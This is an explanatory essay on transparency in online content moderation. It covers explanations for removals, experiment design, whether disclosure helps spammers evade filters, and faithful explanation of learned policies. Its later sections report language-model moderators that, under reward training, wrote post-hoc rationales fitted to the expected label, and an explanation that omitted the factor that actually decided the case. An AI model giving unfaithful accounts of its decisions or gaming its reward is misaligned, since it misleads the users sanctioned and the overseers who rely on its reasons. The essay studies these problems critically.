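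Improvement after a removal can also be misleading. People usually lose a post when they are behaving worse than normal, so their next few posts will tend to be better whatever moderators do. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem by studying ChangeMyView, a debating community where moderators often took some time to delete a comment. They compared what people wrote between breaking a rule and losing the comment with what they wrote afterwards. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

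Nobody has applied an equally careful method to the 32 million posts in the explanation study or to Zhou's removal messages. The link between explanations and later compliance is plausible and recurs in several datasets, but its size is uncertain. Matias's result, the firmest in the field, concerns rules that people saw before posting. The laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem, but most of their participants had no account, audience or friends to lose.

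### Explaining a bad policy well

Explanations might make enforcement seem fairer whether or not it is fair. Jhaver and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether moderators had been right to remove the posts in their survey, so the association they found between explanations and perceived fairness includes any mistaken or biased removals. Similarly, the explanation in Kizilcec's study restored trust without changing anyone's grade.

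People may accept a request even when the reason given for it explains nothing. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier to copy five pages. About 60 per cent of people agreed when the person gave no reason, 94 per cent when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent when the reason was only "because I have to make copies". When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. People seem to examine reasons more closely when more is at stake, so a notice that explains nothing might satisfy someone facing a CAPTCHA but not someone who has lost an account.

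An operator that measured success by complaints and departures could exploit this by testing many versions of a notice and keeping whichever calmed people most, even if that version was dishonest. Zhou and colleagues warn that platforms could use their findings to retain users in ways that undermine genuine compliance or well-being. A learned policy could even choose the wording, if its operator let it select the explanation text and trained it to reduce complaints.

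Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a policy deserves it. Information about the whole system might be harder to misuse than a reassuring notice, because it could show members that the same small group kept losing out. It might also lower trust, which would show that members had understood it.

### The missing test of objectives and changes

The claim that people accept enforcement more readily when they can see how it weights its objectives, or a record of its changes, remains an extrapolation because none of these studies tests it. They vary the reason for one decision, the rules of conduct, the identity of the decision-maker, or the chance to appeal or comment. The students in Kizilcec's third group saw the most of how a system worked, but nobody showed them the designers' trade-offs or told them that the algorithm had changed. Outside moderation, players in a laboratory game over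 a shared resource have tried an explainable mechanism.

X missed a chance to test this in 2022, when it told Community Notes contributors that an algorithm would replace majority rule. It could have shown the announcement to a random half of them first, then compared how many in each half stayed and what they thought of the programme.

A better experiment would run many communities at once. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions* offers part of the method. Its researchers created six communities on Reddit, recruited people through advertisements, and randomly assigned them to communities with paid participation, moderation or neither. Discussion lasted four weeks, and participants took a survey every week and longer ones before and after.

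An experiment on this question would use the same software to choose sanctions in every community and give every sanctioned user the same kind of individual reason. It would vary three other things at random.

| What varies | One half of the communities | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A page shows the weights and budgets | A page of equal length describes how moderators volunteer |
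| Changes | Members see each change and the reason for it | The same changes happen without notice |
| Quality of the policy | Errors fall evenly on members | Errors fall repeatedly on heavy but legitimate users |

The researchers would assign whole communities rather than individual members, because a member who saw the weights would soon tell the others. They would change *w* on the same dates everywhere, once to make enforcement harsher and once to make it milder, so that members weren't reacting only to good news. They would survey everyone in the assigned communities, including people who left, about trust and fairness. Reviewers who didn't know which community a post came from would judge compliance.

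Because the software makes random choices, similar users can get different sanctions. Comparing their opinions would help show how much the outcome matters apart from the process, and comparing communities would help show how much the visibility of enforcement matters.

Six communities would be far too few. Suppose that showing the objectives raised compliance as much as Matias's message did, from 52.5 to 60.9 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, an experiment on unconnected individuals would need

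(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.525 × 0.475 + 0.609 × 0.391) ÷ 0.084² ≈ 542

people on each side. But members of one community influence each other, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 strangers. If 5 per cent of the variation in behaviour lies between communities, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. That makes about 3,200 people on each side, or 33 communities of 100. Checking whether visibility works differently under the fair policy and the unfair one takes about four times as many communities, some 264 in all.

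This last comparison would settle the dispute. If seeing the objectives and changes raised trust equally under both policies, openness would be working as public relations. If it raised trust under the fair policy and lowered it under the unfair one, members would be using what they saw to judge their operator. The experiment would need about 26,000 people. A university would find that many hard to recruit, but it is a small number for a company that put about a million accounts into each of its two main tests of PRO.

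## Does disclosure help people evade enforcement?

If an operator ran that experiment, spammers could also read the page of weights and budgets. Operators and volunteer moderators who hide part of their system fear that disclosure would help spammers more than honest members. A spammer who knows which features make an account look suspicious, and the score at which the software acts, knows what to avoid and can tell thousands of others. An honest member rarely needs the exact score to behave well. Evasion also harms honest members, who see the spam that gets through and are wrongly flagged more often when the operator lowers the threshold to catch it.

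### What Reddit and Wikipedia hide

Much of Reddit's volunteer moderation runs through AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts against conditions the moderators write, such as banned words or a minimum account age. According to *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025), people posted 5.33 billion items on Reddit in the first half of 2024, and moderators and staff removed 3.1 per cent of them. Volunteers made half of those removals, and tools such as AutoModerator automated 71 per cent of the volunteers' actions. If that share holds for removals, the tools removed about 59 million items in six months.

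Reddit members can read a community's published rules and any message that comes with a removal, but by default only moderators can read the AutoModerator configuration, which sets the conditions that the software checks. Moderators may also settle changes in private. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports that r/unpopularopinion's moderators mainly discussed rule changes in a private channel and that two of them ran the automatic system.

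This division makes some sense, because published rules guide people who want to comply and hidden filters catch some of the rest. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, quoted in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), thought that explicit rules might stop some average users, but added that "Bots obviously don't read rules." Volunteer moderators also have little time to replace a filter that has stopped working. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) points out that they often have to review the posts AutoModerator flags or removes and deal with complaints about its removals.

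Wikipedia's edit filters check each edit as someone tries to save it, and can warn the editor, label the edit or block it. Under the guidelines, editors should hide a filter only where necessary, mainly when a persistent vandal would otherwise read the pattern and find a way around it. In 2019, nearly two-thirds of the filters on English Wikipedia were hidden from the public.

Wikipedia's members can still see more than Reddit's can. Private filters have public titles, and the edit filter noticeboard shows when someone has enabled a numbered filter or changed its pattern, though editors are asked not to discuss private filters there in detail. The titles help members check whether the secrecy is justified. In a 2021 discussion in Wikipedia's *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9*, an editor listed nine private filters that, judging by their titles, targeted everyday vandalism, and argued that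 these didn't need to be private. The editor thought there were dozens more.

### Gaming a threshold

Strategic classification is the study of rules for sorting people who can react to the rule. In the standard model, an operator commits to a rule *f* that approves (+1) or refuses (−1) each person. Someone with features *x* then picks the new features *u* that maximise

*f*(*u*) − cost of changing from *x* to *u*.

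Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so a refused person makes the change if it costs less than 2.

Suppose a forum gives each account a whole-number trust score and lets accounts at or above a threshold post links. At first, every honest account scores at least 50 and every spammer scores below 50. People who expect to be refused will raise their score by up to 10 points to get approved.

| Actual threshold | What people believe it is | Result |
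|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, because the forum publishes it | Spammers who scored 40 to 49 get in |
| 50 | 49 | No mistakes, since spammers stop a point short |
| 60 | 60, because the forum publishes it | No mistakes, but honest accounts that scored 50 to 59 must make an effort |
| 60 | 59 | The forum refuses every honest account that scored 50 to 59 |
| 60 | 61 | The forum refuses honest accounts that scored 50, whose owners think 61 is out of reach |

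Secrecy can protect a forum that set its threshold at 50 without accounting for gaming, but it can harm one that set the threshold at 60 to allow for gaming, because honest people then have to reach 60 without knowing that it is the threshold.

The spammers in this example raised their scores by changing only their appearance, and went on spamming. If the score had depended on how many recipients complained, some might have raised it by sending fewer unwanted messages, which would have been better for the forum. Disclosure can lead to either response, and people will tend to choose the easier one. Publishing a limit on unwanted messages mostly encourages better conduct, while publishing that a certain type of browser counts against an account would lead people to switch browsers without reducing abuse.

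### When secrecy makes the rule less accurate

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues study an operator that designs its rule to withstand people who know it exactly, and then hides it. They define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people must guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. If the price is positive, the operator makes fewer mistakes by publishing the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them as the first to show, in this kind of model, that the price can be positive.

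Hiding a rule provably raises the error rate whenever it changes the result for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. For example, suppose the published rule is wrong about 5 per cent of accounts and hiding it changes the result for 14 per cent. Secrecy can correct at most the 5 per cent that were wrong, so at least 9 per cent are new mistakes, and the error rate rises from 5 to at least 9 per cent. Everyone whose result changes goes from approval to refusal, which corrects a mistake if the account belongs to a spammer but creates one if it belongs to an honest user.

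Even good guesses about the rule may not help much. People tend to raise their scores only as far as they think necessary, so scores bunch around the threshold and a small misjudgment can affect many people at once, as when the forum's members believed the threshold was 59 instead of 60. In a simulation with one feature, secrecy still added about 30 percentage points to the error rate after each person had seen around 100 decisions, even though their estimates of the rule were nearly right by then.

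Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 records from Prosper, a lending site, to simulate how applicants would respond. Hiding the approval rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the creditworthy ones were rejected but would have been approved under a published rule. People with few connections on the site did worst because they had fewer decisions to learn from. In moderation, the best-informed people may be abusers, because someone who runs hundreds of accounts sees far more decisions than an honest newcomer does.

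These results depend on both honest and dishonest people trying to learn the rule from examples and acting on what they learn, and on the operator failing to predict how they will misread it. When Ghalme and colleagues assumed that the operator knew exactly how people would respond, the operator could again learn an accurate rule. PRO doesn't fit this model well, because Wilson and colleagues didn't design it to withstand full disclosure, it learns daily from how people have responded, and most honest users never try to influence a scraping classifier. The price of opacity can also be negative, as in the forum with a threshold of 50. So the theory shows that secrecy can backfire, but it isn't enough to conclude that Meta should publish its models.

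### A test with real people in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested what happens when people learn a real decision rule and can earn money by gaming it. They recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded more than 1,000 features of how participants used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. The app resembled those that lenders in Kenya use to decide who gets a small loan.

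For the first few weeks, some participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. Others earned money for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, such as receiving more calls. From this, the researchers estimated how difficult each behaviour was to change. In their model, the size of the change equals the reward per action divided by this difficulty. The difficulty was about 0.03 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of 0.3 cents per action would produce about 10 extra texts but less than one extra call.

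Participants then received challenges, such as earning up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers randomly varied which rule the app used and how much they told participants about it. The standard rule chose features by how well they had predicted income before, while the robust rule also allowed for how easily people could change them. Some participants saw only the goal and the reward. Others also saw the exact weight on each behaviour and had a calculator for working out their earnings.

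Disclosure made the standard rule perform 23 per cent worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The robust rule, which was designed for disclosure, lost 9.3 per cent when participants could see it (standard error 4.2 points). That design therefore reduced the loss by about 59 per cent, although the standard error on that figure is 18.7 points.

The 2020 version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, shows how the rules differed. High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for income took off about 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule took off only 0.11 cents because people can easily send fewer texts. This fits a theoretical result in Frankel and Kartik (2022), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, that a decision-maker should commit to relying less on data people can manipulate than its apparent accuracy would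 suggest.

The 2020 version also reports what people did when they couldn't see the rule. On average, they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, while people who could see it shifted toward the behavior it rewarded. Neither group's changes were large enough to rule out chance.

The experiment is strong evidence that people use what they learn about a rule when they benefit from it, and that better design can reduce the damage. It is weaker evidence of how much damage disclosure would do to a moderation system. The experiment's rules had only three features, whereas few people could turn PRO's many features and models into a plan for gaming it. But the participants were ordinary phone users competing for a few dollars, while professional spammers have more money at stake and can spend months learning. Participants also varied in skill, and those near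 the top of the range found gaming about twice as easy as those near the bottom.

The experiment's conditions also favoured secrecy. Participants had little time to work out a hidden rule, and once they had seen a rule for a goal, the researchers gave them no more hidden challenges with that goal. On a live service, people can work out hidden rules over time. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Meta's scrapers got past Instagram's new warning notice without needing a published document.

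The researchers are still developing the method. An online appendix to the paper (2026), dated 5 August, covers services that already have a rule in use and cases where the operator observes each person only once. Both situations are common in moderation, where an operator can't easily find out how people would behave without enforcement. But the Kenyan study still did not test the method on spammers.

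### Which information would help an evader most

The participants in Kenya saw the whole rule at once, so the experiment can't show which parts of a system are dangerous to reveal. A useful test is whether someone could learn from a piece of information what to change about an account, and by how much.

| Information | Help to an evader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features, thresholds and the models themselves | High | They show what to change and how far |
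| Many decisions with the inputs behind them | High | Outsiders can reconstruct the rule from enough examples |
| Rates of missed abuse, by narrow type | Medium to high | They show where detection is weakest |
| Detailed reasons for a change | Medium | A reason may describe the pattern the software looks for |
| Objective weights | Low to medium | They show which harms the operator treats as minor, but not how it detects them |
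| Budgets | Low | They are totals for all accounts |
| False-alarm rates | Low | They describe mistakes about innocent people |
| Dates of changes | Low in most cases | Active abusers notice when their methods stop working |
| List of sanctions | Low | Anyone who receives a sanction sees it |
| Rate of exploration | Low | It gives the odds but not the next random choice |

Members have a strong claim to see objective weights, so the risk of disclosing them deserves the closest look. In the invented change record, a higher *w* was expected to cut by 7 percentage points the share of flagged accounts that the system disabled. A spammer who read this would learn that their flagged accounts were now less likely to be disabled. But a spammer with 1,000 flagged accounts a day could estimate the share from their own losses to within about 3 percentage points, and would notice a 7-point fall overnight.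 An honest member with one account could not, so keeping such figures secret hides more from honest members than from large-scale abusers.

A better objection to publishing weights for different kinds of abuse is that abusers may switch to a kind with a low weight, such as one given a fifth of the weight of another. The operator could publish broad ranges instead of exact weights, but members also have the most reason to dispute a low weight on something that harms them.

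Budgets don't reveal how to avoid detection either. Disclosing them is riskier if abusers can influence the quantity they limit, because the controller would respond by easing enforcement. An operator worried about this should make the measurement harder to manipulate, since determined abusers may discover the connection even if the budget is secret.

Publishing false-alarm rates, even separately for small groups of users, would help the "power users" and give spammers little useful information. Publishing the overall rate at which software misses abuse is much safer than breaking that rate down by language or type of post, because a high figure in one category points to a gap in detection.

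Wikipedia's editors have already argued about disclosing when filters change. One request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track work on the site's software, was to hide log entries about private filters because the entries could draw unwanted attention. The worry is reasonable when a filter targets one person, who may realise that a change made an hour after his last edit was about him. It matters much less for a system like PRO, whose models change daily.

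Reasons for changes can reveal more. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Edit summaries when someone edits an abuse filter*, someone proposed that editors record a short reason with each change to a filter. Another participant thought this was probably fine for public filters but might expose the contents of private ones. Operators can often avoid this by wording the reason carefully. For example, "We reduced false alarms among new members" explains why a change happened without revealing which feature the engineers removed.

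### Waiting, or choosing who may look

Delaying publication is useful when information loses its value to evaders sooner than to members. A spammer can learn little about today's enforcement from last month's *w*, but members can use it to see how the operator has been balancing harms. Delay may protect models less, because the same features may stay important for years however often the operator refits the models. An operator could check by running a three-month-old model on today's accounts. If the old and current models gave the same sanction in 95 per cent of cases, publishing the old one would reveal most of the current policy.

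Delaying disclosure also harms honest people. Members can't object to a budget in time if they see it a year late. European law gives a sanctioned user at least six months to complain, so details released after that may come too late for her.

Another option is to let selected members see what the public can't. In 2017, a discussion in Wikipedia's *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 3* reached consensus on a new role, the edit filter helper. Under the edit filter helper policy, helpers who aren't administrators can read the code and logs of private filters but can't change the filters. According to a 2024 copy of the policy, English Wikipedia had 23 helpers. They can check whether a private filter does what its title suggests, so other members don't have to rely only on the people who wrote it.

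The group has to stay fairly small. If each of 23 readers had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 21 per cent. With 200 readers, it would be about 87 per cent. A leaked Wikipedia filter may create an evening's work for an editor, but a leaked model could do much more harm to a large platform. Selected readers can't explain everything they have seen, so other members must trust them, and it matters whether the community or the operator chooses them. Outside auditors could examine the models on similar terms, or an operator might use cryptography to prove limited facts about a model without revealing the model itself.

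### How an operator could find out

Leaks also make disclosure hard to test. Björkegren and colleagues point out in their 2020 version that a rule shown to some users can spread to everyone, and the operator can't take it back. An operator could begin with paid testers on a closed copy of its system. One group would get only what the public already knows. A second would also get the objective weights, budgets, false-alarm rates and dates of changes, and a third would get the features and thresholds as well. All three groups would try to keep abusive test accounts running for several weeks and would be paid according to their success.

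Before that, the operator could ask experts which features are easiest to fake. In the Kenyan study, 177 people, including researchers, field staff and online workers, predicted how much participants would change each behaviour for money. The costs implied by their predictions were too low, but their correlation with the measured costs was 0.75, which is good enough for a first ranking.

If the testers who knew the objectives did no better than those who knew only public facts, the operator could release the objectives in a few communities and watch for several months. The longer trial is needed because real abusers are more persistent than testers and share what they learn. The operator would need to count both the abuse that got through and the honest members wrongly sanctioned, because Ghalme and colleagues' work suggests that secrecy may lead to more wrongful sanctions. If abuse didn't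 rise, evasion would no longer be a good reason to hide the objectives. Only the operator can provide the closed copy, but when it refuses to disclose something on the grounds that spammers would exploit it, members can ask whether it has run the test.

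## Can a learned policy be explained truthfully?

Even an operator willing to disclose its objectives and give full reasons would have to work out what those reasons are. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the decision, not just a plausible reason for it. A notice can be unfaithful even if nobody means to deceive. For example, "We disabled your account for automated activity" leaves out the real cause if the same activity would have led to a CAPTCHA under a slightly different weight.

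Members of a community may also want to know different things, and a true answer to one question can say nothing about the others.

| Question | Methods that answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did this account get this sanction? | Reward decomposition and counterfactual explanation |
| What does the policy do in general? | Selected cases, or a simpler rule that imitates the policy |
| What has changed since last month? | A list of the cases on which the two versions disagree |

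### Splitting a score into its parts

A program that learns from rewards usually ranks its options by a single number for each. Reward decomposition keeps the ingredients of that number apart:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = sum of *R*꜀(*s*, *a*) over every type of reward *c*,

where *s* is the situation and *a* the action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces one such design to Van Seijen and colleagues in 2017, who wanted to make learning more efficient. Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested two years later that the separate parts could explain individual decisions, because a single total hides the factors for and against each action.

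PRO is already built this way, with one linear model for each pair of metric and action. The invented figures below are for a suspicious Instagram account after the team added the cost of text messages. Each figure is a predicted effect multiplied by its weight, and lower is better.

| Metric | CAPTCHA | Text-message code | Code minus CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | −40 | −52 | −12 |
| Lost activity | +9 | +6 | −3 |
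| Bug reports | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Spending on messages | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Total | −29 | −35 | −6 |

PRO would send the code. The last column is what *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a reward difference explanation. A shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, gives the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 9 and the scraping advantage is 12, so the operator could write, "We sent a code because we expected it to stop more scraping than a CAPTCHA would." That is true, but it leaves out how close the company's own expenses came to changing the decision. If messages cost twice as much, the code's total would be −27 and the account would get a CAPTCHA.

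Another common method, the saliency map, highlights the inputs a decision was most sensitive to. According to *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), such maps don't truly reflect how a system behaves. A reward decomposition, by contrast, lists quantities that the policy actually compared.

For PRO, the list also needs a line for the random draw that makes exploration possible. Suppose PRO drew −33 for the CAPTCHA and −31 for the code. The draw would have moved the CAPTCHA's score by −4 and the code's by +4, so the account would get the CAPTCHA even though the code had the better expected score. A notice that listed only the expected values would then give a false reason for the choice.

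An explanation can also be faithful when the prediction it explains is poor. Wilson and colleagues measured PRO's error on a scale where 1 is no better than always predicting zero. The error was 0.51 for scraping on both networks, and for days active it was 0.24 on Instagram and 0.33 on Facebook. The decomposition accurately shows a user what PRO predicted for her account, but she may never have scraped anything.

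PRO adds up the effects over a fixed period, but some designs plan further ahead, like the predictive controller that Tessa and colleagues simulated. For systems of this kind, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) calculates the expected outcome at each future step, both for the action the policy chose and for those it rejected. A banned user could then see the system's forecast that her harmful posts would stop at once and the loss of her other activity would build up over weeks.

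### What would have made the difference

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision, usually the smallest one. Take the invented account that the system disables when *w* is 15. Disabling it prevents 50 more units of abuse than a CAPTCHA would, at an extra cost of 3, which the weight turns into 45. Suppose the account made 4,000 requests in an hour, and the extra abuse prevented is proportional to the number of requests. Both of these statements are then true:

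- With fewer than 3,600 requests, the account would have got a CAPTCHA.
- With *w* above 16.7, the account would have got a CAPTCHA.

The first statement points to the owner's conduct and the second to the operator's priorities. An operator that always chose the first would never lie, but its users would come to believe that its decisions depended only on their own conduct. Requiring one counterfactual of each kind would correct this. The first kind is more useful to someone who wants to avoid another sanction. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that explanations based on rewards may help laypeople understand a decision, but that people need more before they can act on them. However, the first kind also reveals 3,600, the number a scraper would most like to know, so the second kind is safer to give.

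When a policy explores, a truthful counterfactual can only be a probability. For example, sending fewer requests might have raised the chance of a CAPTCHA from 30 to 60 per cent, but it would not have guaranteed one.

### Describing the whole policy

Even a perfect explanation of one decision doesn't show members how the system treats people in general. The operator could publish a small number of cases with the sanction each received, but what members learn would depend heavily on which cases it chose. A common method picks situations where the best and worst actions have very different scores, because mistakes there would have serious consequences. Applied to PRO, it would mostly pick accounts that scrape heavily, and members would learn that the system is hard on obvious bots. They would learn more about the weights from cases where the top two actions nearly tie. Neither selection would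 reliably include the "power users", so the operator would have to add cases from groups that members had asked about.

Distillation produces a rule instead of examples. Engineers train a simple model, such as a short list of conditions, to imitate the complex one. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for engineers in another field, distinguishes this from learning a readable policy from the start. Engineers usually test a distilled rule by measuring how often its output matches the original model's. A rule that matches 95 per cent of the time would still describe 5,000 out of 100,000 flagged accounts wrongly, and those are likely to be the unusual ones.

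### The same error rate, different people

Similar averages can also hide a change in the policy. Suppose an operator tests the March and April versions of its policy on the same 1,000 flagged accounts, 900 of them bots and 100 belonging to legitimate users. Both versions let the same 30 bots through. They treat the legitimate users as follows.

| Legitimate users | Accounts | Disabled in March | Disabled in April |
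|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 80 | 16 | 2 |
| Heavy | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Each version makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5 per cent. A monthly report would show no change, although a heavy user's risk of losing her account has risen from 20 to 90 per cent.

To find the change, the operator has to list the accounts that the two versions treat differently. If the two occasional users whose accounts were disabled in April also had them disabled in March, and the four heavy users whose accounts were disabled in March had them disabled again in April, the list has 28 names, 14 of them occasional users who now keep their accounts and 14 of them heavy users who now lose them. Anyone who reads the list will see the pattern, but they couldn't see it from the accurate statement that "the new version agrees with the old one in 97 per cent of cases".

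The comparison is fair only if both versions run on the same accounts with the same random values. Otherwise a change in who uses the service, or chance, could look like a change of policy. The operator can also find the cause by combining old and new parts. If March's models with April's weights give nearly the same sanctions as in March, the change came from the refitted models rather than the weights. This works only while the operator still has the old data, so Meta could do it for last month but not for last year.

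### A learned mechanism rewritten as a rule

An operator can use the simpler rule produced by distillation to replace a learned policy as well as to describe it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, using a game about a shared resource. The mechanism had to deal with people who took without giving back, though the game didn't involve content moderation.

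Four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, a "manager" divided units among them, and each player decided how much to return, keeping the rest as earnings. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could not exceed 200 or recover from zero. Players could sustain the pool indefinitely by keeping no more than 29 per cent of what they received, though each could earn more for a while by keeping everything.

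The researchers began with simple managers that followed the formula

share = *m* × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − *m*) × pool × (the player's part of all returns in the last round).

When *m* is 1, everyone gets the same amount, and when it is 0, each person gets an amount proportional to what they returned. The learned manager was a neural network. Koster and colleagues first used records of 537 games to train artificial players that behaved like people, then trained the manager on these players to maximize total earnings.

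In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 for each manager. Equal shares encouraged free riding, and only 5 per cent of those games reached the end. Under proportional shares, 60 per cent reached the end, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under the learned manager, 65 per cent of games reached the end, and 55 per cent of those still had all four players. Earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under proportional shares. Inequality was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional shares, on a scale where 0 means equal earnings.

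The researchers then examined what the network had learned. It typically withheld units from a player who returned nothing for about one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to draw the player back in. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. They rebuilt the second habit as a rule by letting *m* depend on the pool:

*m* = (pool ÷ 200)²².

The large exponent makes the rule strict until the pool is almost full. A player who returned nothing in the last round would receive 50 units from a pool of 200, about 15 from a pool of 190, about 4 from a pool of 180, and 0.3 from a pool of 160. The rule therefore gives free riders almost nothing when the pool is low and resumes giving to them when it recovers, much as the network did.

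In a second experiment, with 40 groups for each manager, earnings under the rule and the network did not differ significantly, and the rule produced less inequality. For a third experiment, Koster and colleagues retrained the network on more data and used 80 groups for each manager. Players now earned more under the network, but the rule still produced less inequality. On a five-point scale, players rated the rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

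These ratings don't show that people like a policy because it can be explained. Players under the rule read a clear account of how it worked, while players under the network read only that the manager aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible. The researchers deliberately made this message less informative. The rule also divided earnings more equally, which players could see. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give half the groups under each manager the clear account and half the vague one.

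The experiments show that designers can learn something from an opaque policy and write it down. The rule came from studying the network's behavior and produces somewhat different offers, so it isn't a faithful explanation of the network. It became a truthful explanation once the rule itself determined the offers. This was easier than it would be in moderation because the network had stopped learning before people played with it, there were only four players, and none of them could open a new account. For a policy that Meta refits every day, engineers would need to check the rule regularly and accept that it might stop working when scrapers adapted.

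### When the moderator writes its own reasons

A platform can give a language model its policy and a post and ask for a decision with reasons, which seems like an easier solution. Many models first write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that leads to the answer. Users can read these steps, but the steps may not be what produced the decision.

The way companies train these models can make this worse. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta on three real moderation tasks, at first rewarding them for matching the correct label. The models' reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often became a near-empty remark followed by "true" or "false". Factual errors seemed to fall, but largely because shorter texts contain fewer claims. They conclude that the models increasingly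 wrote "post-hoc rationales crafted to align with the ground-truth label".

Showing the models worked examples before the reward training kept the reasoning orderly but led to more factual errors, in well-organised arguments for the right label that had no basis in the policy. A user would find these harder to spot than an empty reason. Liu and colleagues point out that programmers can run code to see if it works, but there is no comparable test for the steps of a moderation argument. They instead had another model mark the reasoning against criteria drawn from the policy, and they report that rewards of this kind improved faithfulness. However, they use "faithfulness" to mean that the model follows its instructions, and a model could follow every instruction and still give a reason that played no part in its decision.

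*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for video advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The model earns points for identifying the right type of violation, for using the right format, and for reasoning that a second model approves. The second model is given the correct label and the guidelines for scoring. If the first model identified a fraudulent advertiser by the style of the subtitles and then wrote a sound argument about exaggerated income claims, it could get full marks, because the second model checks whether the argument fits the policy and has no access to what led to the verdict.

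A decision is also harder to explain truthfully when the operator combines several answers. Liu and colleagues found that a single chain of thought tends to push the model's confidence close to 0 or 100 per cent, so they sample several chains for the same post and average the results. Suppose seven chains out of ten find a violation, four because of a slur and three because of a threat. If the operator removes the post based on the average but sends its author one of the chains about the slur, she will read a reason that only four of the ten chains supported.

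### Millions of small rules

Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that the problem goes deeper than badly written reasons. Facebook's hate speech policy has grown longer and more precise over the years, with lists of forbidden comparisons and explicit exceptions, while enforcement has moved in the opposite direction. Early filters looked for listed words, so a moderator could point to the word that triggered a removal. Later classifiers learned from examples that people had labelled. Language models use patterns learned from enormous amounts of text, and each pattern works like a tiny rule about words, speakers or context. The result, which Keydar and colleagues call "rules by the millions", is that the platform publishes a few dozen rules but enforces a vast number that nobody wrote or can list.

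Keydar and colleagues ran a small test on Google's Gemini. They gave it a definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim about who owns the American media. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech when it stood alone and when the text attributed it to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but not when the text attributed it to the New York Times. They take this as evidence that the model responds to context systematically, while the learned rule behind the response remains inaccessible.

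None of the three explanations mentions the source, although the source was the only thing that changed. An author who read that her post "promotes an antisemitic trope" would not know that it would have been allowed with a different attribution. The test shows that a fluent explanation can omit the deciding factor, but it covers only one statement and one model, so it can't show how often this happens.

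Human moderators also act on habits they can't fully describe, and Keydar and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended legal standards have always left room for discretion. Models differ partly in scale, since one model can apply the same hidden habit to millions of posts. That also makes the habit easier to detect. An outsider can have a model judge the same post a thousand times with small variations, which wouldn't be possible with a person. Listing the millions of rules may be impossible, but anyone with access can test whether a particular detail affects the decision.

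A more modest system can give only a community's own rules as reasons. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained small models to identify which of a community's rules a comment breaks, using about 40,000 comments from Lemmy and 50,000 from Reddit. Their multiple-choice version did better than earlier systems, and it can't invent a rule because it must choose from the community's list. When members amend the list, the model can apply the new text without retraining, so a community could test a proposed rule on last month's comments and see which decisions would change. But members still can't see why the model chose one rule over another, and it learned from moderators' stated reasons, which may not have been their real ones.

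### Should operators use only models people can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. On data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences, she thinks careful work usually produces a simple model that does about as well.

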